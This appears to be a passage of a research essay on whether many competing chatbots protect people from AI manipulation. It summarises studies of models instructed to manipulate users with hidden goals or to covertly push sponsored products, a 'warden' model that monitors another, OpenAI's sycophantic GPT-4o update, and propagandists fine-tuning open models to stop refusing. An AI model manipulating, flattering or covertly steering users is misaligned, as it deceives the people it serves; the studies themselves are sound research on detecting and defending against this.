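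Buyl and colleagues conclude that a model's ideological position seems to reflect its creator's worldview. They prefer having many different models to rules forcing every model to be neutral. As with McKenna's vaccination chatbot, people would disagree about which answers were neutral, and whoever enforced neutrality would apply one side's idea of it to every chatbot.

The word "creators" may suggest more intention than the results can prove. A Chinese company could build a model with a Chinese outlook by training it on a lot of Chinese text, without anyone deciding what it should say about politicians. Buyl and colleagues also found that the same model judged people differently when the question was in another language, which its owner's ideology alone cannot explain. Dilution works just as well when the slants are unintended. But if much of the variety comes from language and training text,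 that variety could shrink as companies train on more of the same material.

Models can differ in their politics and still share mistakes. A company can change its model's political answers quickly, as xAI did with Grok. It has far less control over the millions of facts that the model takes from the web, and usually less reason to change them. Two chatbots could therefore disagree about whether the revenue from the data-centre tax is worth losing 100 jobs, when both took that number from the trade association. The resident would see them disagree and have no reason to doubt the number.

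Which kind of similarity between models matters more depends on who is doing the manipulating. If a provider secretly slants its model's answers, political differences between models matter most, because rivals with other aims are unlikely to have added the same instruction. The shared mistakes in Kim and colleagues' data are then a minor concern, and most are probably not manipulation, since nobody was trying to achieve anything by them. If an outsider plants a claim in a source that all the models use, political variety gives little protection, and it matters much more whether the models find and judge facts independently.

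The results of Buyl and colleagues are mildly encouraging for dilution. The evidence on shared mistakes and shared sources is more discouraging for checking, because a left-wing chatbot and a right-wing chatbot cannot correct each other if both have missed the town's cost estimate.

None of these researchers measured ρ, the correlation between providers' pushes that limits how far dilution can work. The 60% agreement on wrong answers does not measure ρ, because a model can pick the wrong date for a battle without pushing anyone towards a political position. The differences Buyl and colleagues found suggest that ρ is below 1 for judgements of politicians. It could be much higher on subjects where the companies share a financial interest, such as AI regulation. To estimate it, researchers would have to ask rival chatbots about such subjects and record which way each one leans and which facts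 they all leave out.

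## Do people consult more than one model, and does it help?

One chatbot's answer can correct another's only if someone reads both. How often that happens depends on exposure diversity, the number of models one person consults on a question. Many people now use several chatbots, but not necessarily for the same question.

### How many people use several chatbots

In February 2026, 44% of American adults used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Microsoft's Copilot and 14% Meta AI, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026). With the three smaller chatbots in the survey, the shares add up to 116%. Only about half of adults use chatbots at all (Pew Research Center, 2026), so chatbot users use more than two on average.

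Some surveys give much higher figures. Only 17.6% of the 237 people in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) used a single platform, and 93% of survey respondents in *LLMartini* (2025) used two or more models. Both groups were probably keener on AI than most people. A quarter of the 237 used the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, for example, compared with a tenth of American AI users in a larger survey.

That larger survey, of 1,999 American AI users in June 2026, is the most informative because it covered what people used each assistant for. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports that four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% had different main assistants for different kinds of task. Claude was the main assistant for 7% of users overall but for a third of coding tasks, which suggests that many people keep it for programming and use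 another chatbot for everything else.

A resident who writes code with Claude and asks ChatGPT about the data-centre tax uses two chatbots but gets only one answer about the tax. Zou didn't ask how often people put the same question to two assistants, and no representative survey seems to have measured it. *One Is Not Enough* (2026) describes people who combine models within a single task, but the study was small and its participants were mostly designers, engineers and graduate students. Most users probably still consult only one model on most questions.

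### What keeps people with one assistant

Phone defaults are part of the explanation. Among people who use dedicated AI platforms, 73% of Android owners used Gemini, compared with 49% of iPhone owners, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits*. Google makes both Android and Gemini, and PYMNTS attributes the gap to default placement. The two groups of owners may differ in other ways too, but PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With* also suggests that defaults matter. Among people who used a phone's built-in assistant, 37% still used Google Assistant, an older product that Google is preparing to retire. The AI summaries above Google's search results are another default.

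Stored memory gives people a reason to stay with the model they have chosen. ChatGPT remembers earlier conversations, and Google has given Gemini access to users' search histories. Buttle (2025), in *Publishers will lose out if generative AI becomes another duopoly*, argues that these features are meant to make leaving harder as well as to improve the answers. Buttle compares them to a personal assistant whom an executive keeps for decades because they know everybody's birthday and favourite restaurant. Such ties can be strong among phone users. The British competition authority found that only 8% of recent iPhone buyers had switched from Android, and 5% of recent Android buyers from an iPhone.

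Subscriptions work in a similar way, because having paid for one assistant is a reason to use it for everything. In Zou's survey, about a third of ChatGPT's and Claude's users were on a paid plan. Some users didn't choose their assistant. Only 28% of Copilot users on paid plans had bought the plan themselves, and the rest had it through an employer or a school.

But barriers to switching can't fully explain why people stick with one assistant. In the same survey, people whose main assistant was Gemini reported the lowest barriers, yet they were the least likely to use different assistants for different tasks, apparently because they saw no reason to.

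An experiment in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) also supports this. In it, 1,884 Americans evaluated the answers of four AI systems and later chose one to help them, with payment for accuracy. The paper reports that 71% returned to a model they had preferred before, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. Its figures imply that about 77% did so when they could see the brand names and 65% when neutral labels hid them. Some of this is people sticking with a model they had good reason to like, and some is probably habit.

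People also tend to trust a chatbot more if they use it, though use may not be the cause. Zou found that 76% of Claude's users ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who knew of it but didn't use it. The gap for ChatGPT was 24 percentage points. So when a second chatbot corrects the familiar one, many people will already trust the second one less.

People leave a provider when it publicly does something they dislike, but a hidden slant gives them no such reason to leave. PYMNTS cites reports that OpenAI's contract with the US defence department in February 2026 set off a wave of uninstalls, and that Claude reached the top of Apple's US app chart the same month.

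### Which chatbot people choose

People who want a second opinion also have to choose which model to ask, and that choice may follow party lines. In Törnberg and colleagues' experiment, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The difference between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 in the later one, even though accurate answers earned money in the later task.

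Choices were more lopsided when the chatbots had an obvious political side. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested two fact-checking chatbots built on the same OpenAI model. One could search only left-leaning outlets and was instructed to reflect left-leaning principles, and the other was its right-leaning counterpart. When participants could choose between them, 88.8% of liberals and 64.2% of conservatives picked the one from their own side.

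Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* describes a large study of how Americans perceive political bias in AI, and reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents did not seem to want flattering AI that kept them in an echo chamber. But Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* cites research suggesting that people prefer personalised chatbots that share their views, even though these leave them less informed. Both findings can be true, since people may sincerely want a fair chatbot and then think the one that agrees with them is the fairest.

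A chatbot's political reputation can also differ from the slant of its answers. Participants in the perception study judged Grok the most left-wing of the models released by late summer 2025, although its owner has promoted it as an alternative to liberal AI. A Republican who chooses Grok for its politics may be relying on its brand rather than its answers.

The openly partisan chatbots have the same problem. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave two political quizzes to five mainstream chatbots and two from conservative social networks, Gab's Arya and Truth Social's Truth Search. Arya landed in the most right-wing category of one quiz, and it rated Republicans 70 out of 100 and Democrats 20. It also gave inconsistent answers to 42.5% of the questions when asked them three times. Truth Search cited conservative outlets almost exclusively, but it still scored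 left of centre on both quizzes. It runs on the AI search engine Perplexity, and Truth Social had apparently changed little except the sources. Someone who switched to it from a mainstream chatbot for a different view of the world would have got different sources but much the same view.

People who choose the same chatbot may still get different answers, because some chatbots adapt to the user's politics. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested six AI systems with scripted users who were identical except for a randomly assigned political identity. OpenAI's GPT consistently adjusted its positions to suit the user, while Google's Gemma refused nearly everyone. Grok accommodated conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. Claude declined to take a position with most users. It engaged more with conservatives but didn't adopt their views.

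A chatbot can tailor its answers to a user's politics even if the user never announces them. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) put partisan statements into ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions, then asked it eight questions on other subjects. The answers varied with the views ChatGPT had inferred, and some recommended going to church. The memory that keeps people with one assistant can therefore also make its answers more agreeable to them. It also makes comparing chatbots less useful, since several can all learn to please the same user.

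### Separate audiences

If Democrats and Republicans use different chatbots, the chatbots' answers may become more different. Companies further train chatbots on users' reactions to their answers, so a chatbot with mostly Republican users could learn to please Republicans, attract more of them and learn still more from their reactions. Törnberg and colleagues call this a "centrifugal alignment spiral".

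To test the training step, the researchers made two copies of each model. They trained one on simulated feedback from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other on feedback from an audience with those proportions reversed. The simulations were based on real survey answers. They then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties disagree strongly. The two copies of a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family chose different answers to 40.9% of the questions, compared with 20.6% for an open-weight OpenAI model and 12.1% for a Mistral model. In every run, the copies differed, on average, in the direction of their audiences' politics. With gentler training, the Qwen and Mistral copies differed on fewer than 4% of the questions.

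The researchers then simulated 5,000 users choosing repeatedly among four models. Each model has a political position z between −1 (left) and 1 (right), and after each round it moves according to

new z = z + η(f − z) − λz,

where f is the average position in the feedback from its current users, η is how strongly it learns from them, and λ is how strongly its maker pulls it back to neutral. If the audience stayed the same, the model would stop moving at z = f × η / (η + λ). With the main simulation's values of 0.05 and 0.01, that is five sixths of the way to its users' average view. Raising λ to 0.05 would stop it halfway. In the simulation the audience doesn't stay the same, because people move towards the model closest to them, and small initial differences between the models grew.

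This is a warning about what could happen, not a description of the market. The spiral occurs only when users care a good deal about political fit and companies' models learn strongly from their own users. It disappeared when all the models learned from everyone's feedback. Nobody has shown that people would notice the differences this training produces and switch models because of them. The 90/10 audiences were also far more partisan than the choice experiment would suggest. So far, the big chatbots haven't diverged much politically. Brookings found that the mainstream ones other than Grok still leaned left when they answered at all.

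Such a spiral would help pluralism by making the models more different, which dilution requires, but it would also make any one person less likely to encounter those differences.

A pluralist can reply that some sorting of people among models is still safer than everyone using the same one. Andrew Hall, quoted by Stanford GSB, thinks having separate models for different political views "lowers the stakes" because no company would seem to dictate values to everyone. But he also asks whether it is good for people to have an AI that only tells them what they already believe.

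It matters how many people choose the chatbot that shares their view. Suppose half the town supports the tax and half opposes it, and a slanted chatbot moves its users by 2 points, as in the earlier calculation. If there are two chatbots, each pushes its users toward the view most of them already hold.

| Market | Shift in the town's average support | How much further apart the camps move |
|---|---|---|
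| One slanted chatbot | 2 points | 0 |
| Two chatbots, chosen at random | 0 | 0 |
| Two chatbots, 60% of each camp choosing the congenial one | 0 | 0.8 points |
| Two chatbots, 90% of each camp choosing the congenial one | 0 | 3.2 points |

The 60% row matches the larger gap in the choice experiment, because a split of 60 to 40 in one camp and 40 to 60 in the other is a difference of 20 points. At that level, the reply looks right, because the town avoids a 2-point shift that could decide the vote and its camps end up only slightly further apart. At 90%, the camps end up much further apart. The pushes also don't fully cancel if one camp sorts more than the other. With the choices He and colleagues recorded, the camps would move about 2.1 points apart and the average would shift about half a point towards the liberal side.

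Like dilution in general, mild sorting protects the outcome of the vote without protecting individual voters from manipulation. Sorting also makes hidden influence more likely to push a resident in a direction they won't question.

### A second model that watches the conversation

One could add a second model to the conversation instead of expecting people to seek out a rival chatbot. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Wardens* with a "warden", a model that reads a conversation as it happens and privately advises the user when it detects manipulation. The warden can't block or change the other model's messages, and the user can ignore its advice.

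The researchers recruited 120 people through the research platform Prolific, with an average age of about 30. Each person made decisions in four invented situations after talking to an AI for 9 to 11 turns:

- **Hiring:** choosing between two job candidates, with the manipulative AI favouring the weaker one.
- **File access:** setting up a website with a coding assistant, which tried to get access to the user's whole home folder.
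- **Investment:** choosing one of three funds with an AI broker, which pushed a worse fund that paid it a high fee.
- **Board pitch:** choosing between a safe and a risky business plan, with the AI pressing for the risky one although the data suggested it might pay less.

The AI was manipulative in two of the four situations, chosen at random, and honest in the other two. Some participants had a warden in all four situations, and the others had none. Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the manipulator, and the older, weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash played the warden.

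The manipulator got its target decision 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The rate fell by 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for file access, 38 for the board pitch and 19 for hiring. The drop for hiring was too small to be statistically significant in a study of this size.

The researchers also ran 16,212 conversations in which a language model played the user. These covered 14 situations and seven families of models. The 21.2-point reduction for a weak warden comes from these simulated conversations, so it does not measure the effect on people.

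| | 120 people | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulator succeeds, no warden | 65.4% | 34.7% |
| Manipulator succeeds, with a warden | 30.4% | 12.3% on average |
| Manipulator succeeds, warden no more capable than the user it protects | Not tested | 13.5% |
| Manipulator succeeds, warden as capable as the manipulator | Not tested | 10.8% |
| Fall in good decisions when the AI was honest | 8.6 points | 14.8 points |

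The simulations are useful for comparing wardens. A strong warden was only a little better than a weak one, which is good news if the most persuasive models belong to the companies that people need protection from. The manipulator succeeded 23 points less often when the warden could explain its concern than when it could send only a fixed warning. But simulated users followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did, so none of these numbers should be used as estimates for people.

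The human result also has limits. The manipulator was instructed to pursue a hidden goal, which made it more focused on one aim than an ordinary chatbot. The study had no group that decided without AI, so some of the 65.4% might have made the worse choice anyway. Just knowing that a warden was watching could also have made people suspicious, so it isn't clear how much of the protection came from the warden's advice.

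The warden also made people warier of honest help. In the hiring task, it too often flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. This is worrying because a question like the data-centre tax is mostly about weighing considerations. The warden worked best against appeals to guilt, pressure or plainly excessive requests. A chatbot that politely mentions job losses and leaves out the town's cost estimate shows none of these signs, and a warden that is given only the conversation can't detect that the provider owns two data centres.

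Even so, this is the best direct evidence that a second model can protect a person, and the effect was large. The existence of ChatGPT and Claude didn't help the participants without a warden, because neither model was part of the conversation when Gemini argued for the high-fee fund. The warden, a model with a different job, helped by reading the same conversation and commenting before the participant decided. In the economic theory of rival persuaders, too, rivals protect a listener only if the listener hears them.

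The experiment doesn't show that the second model needs a different owner, because Google made both the manipulator and the warden, which differed in their instructions. The argument for an independent warden is that a provider that secretly slants its chatbot would be unlikely to supply a warden that exposes the slant. The simulations suggest that using an independent warden is practical, since wardens from every model family reduced manipulation by other companies' models.

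*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) supports the same idea with a different experiment, in which 488 people asked for advice from a model with a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that marked manipulative phrases, named the tactic and explained what the model might gain from it. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the model's objective. In earlier interviews with 12 people, most ignored a side panel listing every tactic found so far because they found it overwhelming, but they did read short labels attached to the messages. If most people ignore a panel beside the chat, few are likely to open a second app to check an answer they have no reason to doubt.

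A warden has to read everything its user writes, which many people may dislike. Zou asked respondents to choose between imaginary subscription plans. They valued keeping human reviewers out of their conversations at $11.20 a month, but keeping the conversations out of AI training at only $2.97. They might therefore accept a machine reader more easily than a human one, particularly if it ran on their own device, as Wachowiak and colleagues suggest.

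### Several voices on one screen

Another approach is to show users several answers at once. LLMartini lets users compare and combine answers from different models. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, a review of research on chatbot design, proposes having several AI characters with different outlooks answer side by side, so that users have to weigh the answers instead of accepting one polished reply.

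But the same model usually plays all the characters. They may disagree about values, but they share the model's gaps, and whoever owns the model decides which characters appear. A provider that wanted to defeat the tax could present a seemingly balanced group of a worried employer, a worried worker and a mild supporter of the tax.

The review itself cites, as a reason for caution, 2025 experiments by Song and colleagues in which groups of AI agents shifted people's opinions on subjects such as self-driving cars and violent video games. Larger groups shifted opinions more, and younger and less educated people were more susceptible. Several agents that agree can therefore put more pressure on a person than one, even if they all come from the same source. Most research on diverse AI answers has relied on automated scores or expert ratings, so little is known about how ordinary users respond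 to such answers.

It is unclear whether people become more careful when answers conflict or simply keep the one they like. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* argues that very persuasive AI could intensify motivated reasoning, the tendency to look for arguments that support what we already want to believe. When there is a persuasive case for every position, anyone can find one for their own. The paper also warns of an opposite danger, that people would no longer have good reason to trust any belief they had reached through argument.

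He and colleagues' results are more reassuring about whether people will listen to a chatbot with different politics, but less so about whether they will judge its claims carefully. People trusted false headlines less after a fact-check whether or not the chatbot shared their politics. A chatbot from the other side was less effective only at raising trust in true headlines that were also politically distant from the participant. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) also finds partisans more willing to talk to an AI that speaks for the other party than to a human opponent. So people can learn from a chatbot they wouldn't have chosen. But He and colleagues' participants also changed their minds when the fact-check was wrong or inconclusive. Each headline went to only one chatbot, so the study didn't test how people decide between two verdicts.

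Participants in Wachowiak and colleagues' study did face conflicting advice, and they resisted the manipulator most of the time. This was probably easier because they had no political stake in the choice of a fund or a job candidate. When people started with a preference, the second adviser sometimes strengthened it. Some participants in the investment task were already inclined to avoid the worst outcome, and they became more cautious when the warden cast suspicion on an honest broker's sound advice about average returns. A resident with no opinion on the data-centre tax may look up the cost estimate after two chatbots disagree, but one who already opposes the tax can accept the answer about jobs and dismiss the other as biased.

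## Could more models mean more manipulation?

Each new chatbot can act as a check on the others, but it is also one more system that somebody can use to manipulate people. A critic of pluralism can argue that this risk outweighs the benefit. Rival providers make money in similar ways, so they may all have reason to steer or flatter their users. Propagandists and fraudsters also get more models to choose from, including models that no provider supervises. And if hundreds of providers each serve a few people, it may be impossible to monitor them all.

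### A bookshop with hidden sponsors

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how far a chatbot can steer shoppers when its operator has something to sell. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose a book they expected to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. The software randomly designated a fifth of the books it showed as sponsored.

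About 400 people used an ordinary search engine that put sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. In one group the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the other three groups the researchers told it to persuade people to take the sponsored books.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
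|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score measures what share of the books a participant named as promoted were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias score zero.

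Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, offer a way to put a number on such steering. Let x be a product, and take the probability that the model recommends it or the user selects it. Then

commercial influence = P(x | with the intervention) − P(x | without it).

Outsiders can rarely measure the second term, because they don't know what the chatbot would have answered without the sponsor. Here sponsorship was assigned at random, so people would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time anyway. The influence was therefore about 41 percentage points when the chatbot tried to persuade, and still about 21 when it also hid the attempt.

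The models rarely lied. They praised nearly all the sponsored books, but praise didn't predict which conversations would succeed. The best predictors were adding caveats to the other books and describing them in flat, unappealing terms, followed by linking the sponsored book to the reader's tastes. These are only correlations, because the models chose their own tactics. Personal tailoring added almost nothing in the British political experiments, so Floridi's emphasis on it may fit shopping better than politics, where people have fewer tastes to appeal to.

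Few participants noticed that their chatbot was biased. Among those whose chatbot tried to persuade them without disguise or warning, 22.3% reported any bias. Those who noticed were usually right about which books it had promoted, so the hard part was becoming suspicious.

The warning and the labels mostly failed to solve that problem. The fall from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people read the label as a fact about the book and didn't connect it with how the chatbot was arguing. The chatbot argued almost identically with and without the labels, and it occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. After the researchers explained the experiment, people who had seen the labels lost as much enthusiasm for their books as people who had not, which suggests that the explanation was new to both groups.

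Participants could also swap their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book in every group, with no significant differences between groups, and after the explanation the share fell by only about 5 points in the groups that had faced persuasion. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of real conviction, but it may be due as much to the product being a novel. The sponsored books were on average as good as the others, so a reader who ended up with one had lost little, while a person steered into a bad pension would have more to regret.

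The researchers found no significant difference between any two of the five models, which is the result that matters most for pluralism. They conclude that the ability belongs to the current generation of leading models as a class. That is probably right, but with about 80 people per model in each group, the study could have missed a 15-point difference between two models. Still, all five clearly followed their instructions, even though five companies in two countries had trained them. A shopper who switched models would have gained nothing if both shops had written the same instructions.

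Salvi and colleagues also told participants not to use any other AI model or look the books up on the web, which ruled out the remedy pluralists have in mind. This restriction was sensible for measuring persuasion, but it means nobody knows how many of the 61% would have chosen differently after a second opinion.

### Who pays for the answers

Chatbot advertising is growing fast, though so far in a milder form. OpenAI began selling ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. By October it offered them in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* put the number of advertisers at 20,000 in late August. After the Cyber Monday sales, OpenAI's finance chief said the business had reached an annual rate of $3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar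 Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), but a rate measured just after a shopping holiday may not last.

Current chatbot ads are poor evidence that providers manipulate anyone. OpenAI labels its ads, places them below the answer and says they don't influence it. Microsoft's Copilot also keeps ads below the answer, while Google can show them above, below and, in some countries, inside its AI Overviews. The nearest equivalent in the bookshop was the chatbot that listed sponsored books first and described them neutrally, and it had little effect.

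Qiu and Mei distinguish four levels of commercial influence. A chatbot can name a product, frame a subject so that a kind of product looks attractive, guide the user towards an action, or, over months, shape what the user wants. Companies have mostly kept to the first level, where a label is possible. The worry is that they will move to the others, where there may be no advertisement to label. For example, a chatbot could answer a question about back pain by dwelling on mattresses, and every sentence could be accurate.

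Providers are also connecting ads more closely to the conversation. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that works out from several messages what a user wants and runs the auction for the ad space. In the United States, Google has extended ads to follow-up questions in AI Mode, its conversational search (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). In December, Dosi (2026, *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*) reported a Google DeepMind job listing that pointed to conversation-based ads in Gemini, which had carried no ads in May.

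Competition could push providers further towards manipulation. In the bookshop, active persuasion led to more than twice as many sponsored choices as placement did. Advertisers would presumably pay more for it, so a company that refused to sell it would have less money for its next model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once called ads a "last resort". OpenAI now describes them as one of the ways it pays for the free version of ChatGPT (*A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026).

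But a monopolist would want advertisers' money too, so it would also have an incentive to steer users. This part of the objection is a better reason to think that extra providers may not help than that they do harm. Extra providers do harm only if competition makes providers accept business that a monopolist with secure profits would have turned down.

Extra providers also help less than one might expect, because one advertiser can buy from all of them, even if their owners are independent. If the sponsors differ, most of the benefit goes to the sponsors' competitors. Suppose chatbots can steer 20 of every 100 shoppers to a promoted book. If one provider serves all 100 and promotes one publisher, that publisher gains 20 sales. If five providers split the shoppers equally and each promotes a different publisher, each publisher gains four. That is fairer to the publishers, but 20 shoppers still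 end up with a book that somebody paid to promote.

Competition has given users one real alternative. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads and of advertisers' influence, so a user who dislikes ads can switch to it. Under a monopoly there would be no such offer. But the promise covers only conversations in Claude itself. Any shop that builds on a model can write its own instructions for it, as the researchers did for the five models in the bookshop, one of which was Claude Opus 4.5.

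Models do differ somewhat in how readily they comply. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) begins from a study by Wu and colleagues of 23 leading models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after a gentle nudge from the operator. A traveller who compared several models might have found one that didn't. The paper's own remedy works with a single model. Asking for a table, in a request of about thirty tokens (roughly twenty words), defeated the sponsored recommendations in twelve models. This makes sense given the bookshop results, since a table has the same columns for every option, which makes it awkward to describe one flight warmly and the rest in half a line. But people who suspect nothing won't think to ask for one.

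### The update that flattered everyone

Even with no advertiser involved, a provider's model can tend to tell users what they want to hear, which developers call sycophancy. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

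OpenAI does not seem to have intended this. For this update, it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward a model's answers in post-training. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company believes that the ratings, together with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

OpenAI's checks missed the problem for a related reason. The company tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it, but had no specific test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users and released the update. The company changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

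This flattery was close to manipulation as defined here, because it exploited a weakness, although no person intended it. Carroll and colleagues predicted this kind of behavior in systems that learn from approval. Any provider that trains on its users' reactions runs the same risk, and as far as is known, most do some training of this kind.

It is less clear how much competition contributed. OpenAI doesn't mention rivals in its account, and a monopolist could make the same mistake, because it too would want to know whether users liked its product. Still, a company that is losing users to other chatbots has more reason to care about short-term approval, and one that trains its model to be franker than the others may lose users who dislike frankness. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days because the problem was so obvious. A model that flattered users slightly, raising approval without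 unsettling anybody, would have passed the same tests and stayed in use.

The episode also gives one reason to favour pluralism. One company's mistake changed the tone of the world's most popular chatbot for everybody who used that model. OpenAI wrote of its responsibility "with so many people depending on a single system for guidance". If those people had been using twenty different systems, such a mistake would have reached fewer of them, as long as the other systems' developers had not made it too.

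### Models that nobody supervises

When people use ChatGPT or Gemini, each request goes to the provider's computers. The provider can train the model to refuse some requests, look for signs of abuse and close accounts. An open-weight model runs on the user's own machine, where the provider can't monitor use or cut off access. The user can also train the model further until it stops refusing, and people share such "uncensored" versions online. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) argues that small open-weight models therefore suit covert work and put propaganda within reach of small groups and even individuals with ordinary hardware.

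Esposito, Entsminger and Tse anticipated something like this in a January 2024 article for Project Syndicate. They imagined specialised models that would each offer a different truth to a target group, "an AI for each ideology". They expected competition between them to make disinformation and fraud easier and cheaper, and thought that labelling AI interfaces would do little to protect people. The bookshop experiment supports their view of labels, but the partisan chatbots that exist so far are rather weak versions of what they described.

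*Risks from AI persuasion*, a forum post, takes the idea further by suggesting that if persuasion became very powerful, the ideologies that spread most aggressively might win out, and people might shield themselves and their children from all outside material for fear that another group's AI would manipulate them. The author calls complete isolation an extreme scenario, but it is useful for pluralists to consider because it would mean that almost no one consults more than one model, even though many exist.

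Several influence operations have already used open-weight models. CopyCop is a Russian network that publishes propaganda on more than 300 fake news websites, according to OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025). Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* identifies two uncensored versions of a small Llama 3 model from Meta that the network was probably running on its own computers to write articles. CopyCop's targets included Moldova and Armenia before their elections.

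A Chinese case shows more directly what happens when one provider refuses. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a user who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert operation against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user also had it edit progress reports on what the user called "cyber special operations", and from these OpenAI concluded that Chinese law enforcement had apparently carried out the operation without ChatGPT. The wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own machines, especially Chinese models. HEAL Security lists DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 among the models used.

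Other operators divide the work between models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that they typically plan with ChatGPT and carry out the plan with another tool. A Russian operator, for instance, used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for a video model.

Having several independent providers is a disadvantage against an outside propagandist, who needs only one model to comply. Suppose each provider's model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time, independently of the others. With one provider, the propagandist gets help 10% of the time. With five to try, the chance that at least one will help is 41%, and with ten it is 65%. If one of them is an uncensored model on the propagandist's own computer, the chance is 100%, however strict the rest are. Independence does protect the town from an owner who wants to slant the answers, because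 the other providers are unlikely to join in.

Propagandists use closed models too. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test built from real Russian, Chinese and Iranian material, cites reports by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft of state-backed misuse of their products. One case resembles the vote on the data-centre tax. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), people who were probably in China used ChatGPT to write social media posts against new American data centres while posing as Americans of various backgrounds. But because they were using a closed model, OpenAI could see what they were doing, and it banned them.

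That difference also distorts the evidence. Most of what we know about these operations comes from companies that could read the requests. Outsiders know about the local models in the Japanese case largely because someone used ChatGPT to edit the paperwork. A more careful group that did everything on its own machines would not appear in any provider's report, so the documented cases probably understate the use of open-weight models by an unknown amount.

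The cases suggest that a lack of models had not held these groups back. Hundreds of staff and thousands of accounts cost far more than downloading a model. The claim that open models will let small groups and individuals run effective campaigns is still mostly a forecast.

### Who would watch them all?

The third part of the objection is about accountability. Regulators and journalists know where to look if two companies answer most questions, but if two thousand do, each with its own system prompt, much of what the companies tell people will go unexamined.

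In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from nine developers on two tasks: reversing an opinion and manipulating a vote. Their results give little reason to think that auditors could narrow the field by concentrating on the models that can persuade.

| Model | Developer | Open-weight | Shifted an opinion | Manipulated a vote |
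|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | No | 98.8% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | No | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | Zhipu AI | Yes | 97.1% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | No | 95.5% | 87.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | MiniMax | Yes | 95.3% | 68.0% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | No | 92.2% | 79.2% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | ByteDance | Yes | 90.7% | 91.7% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | Yes | 89.0% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | No | 82.6% | 65.3% |
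| Doubao Seed 1.8 | ByteDance | No | 82.2% | 94.4% |

These percentages don't show what share of voters a chatbot could win over, because the party being persuaded was another language model. The opinion column also counts any movement in the intended direction as a success, however small. Liu and colleagues attribute the results partly to the target model, since developers train models to be agreeable, which makes them give way easily. With extra training, the researchers cut the average opinion shift by 62% in one small model and by 49% in a larger one. People were harder to persuade in the political experiments.

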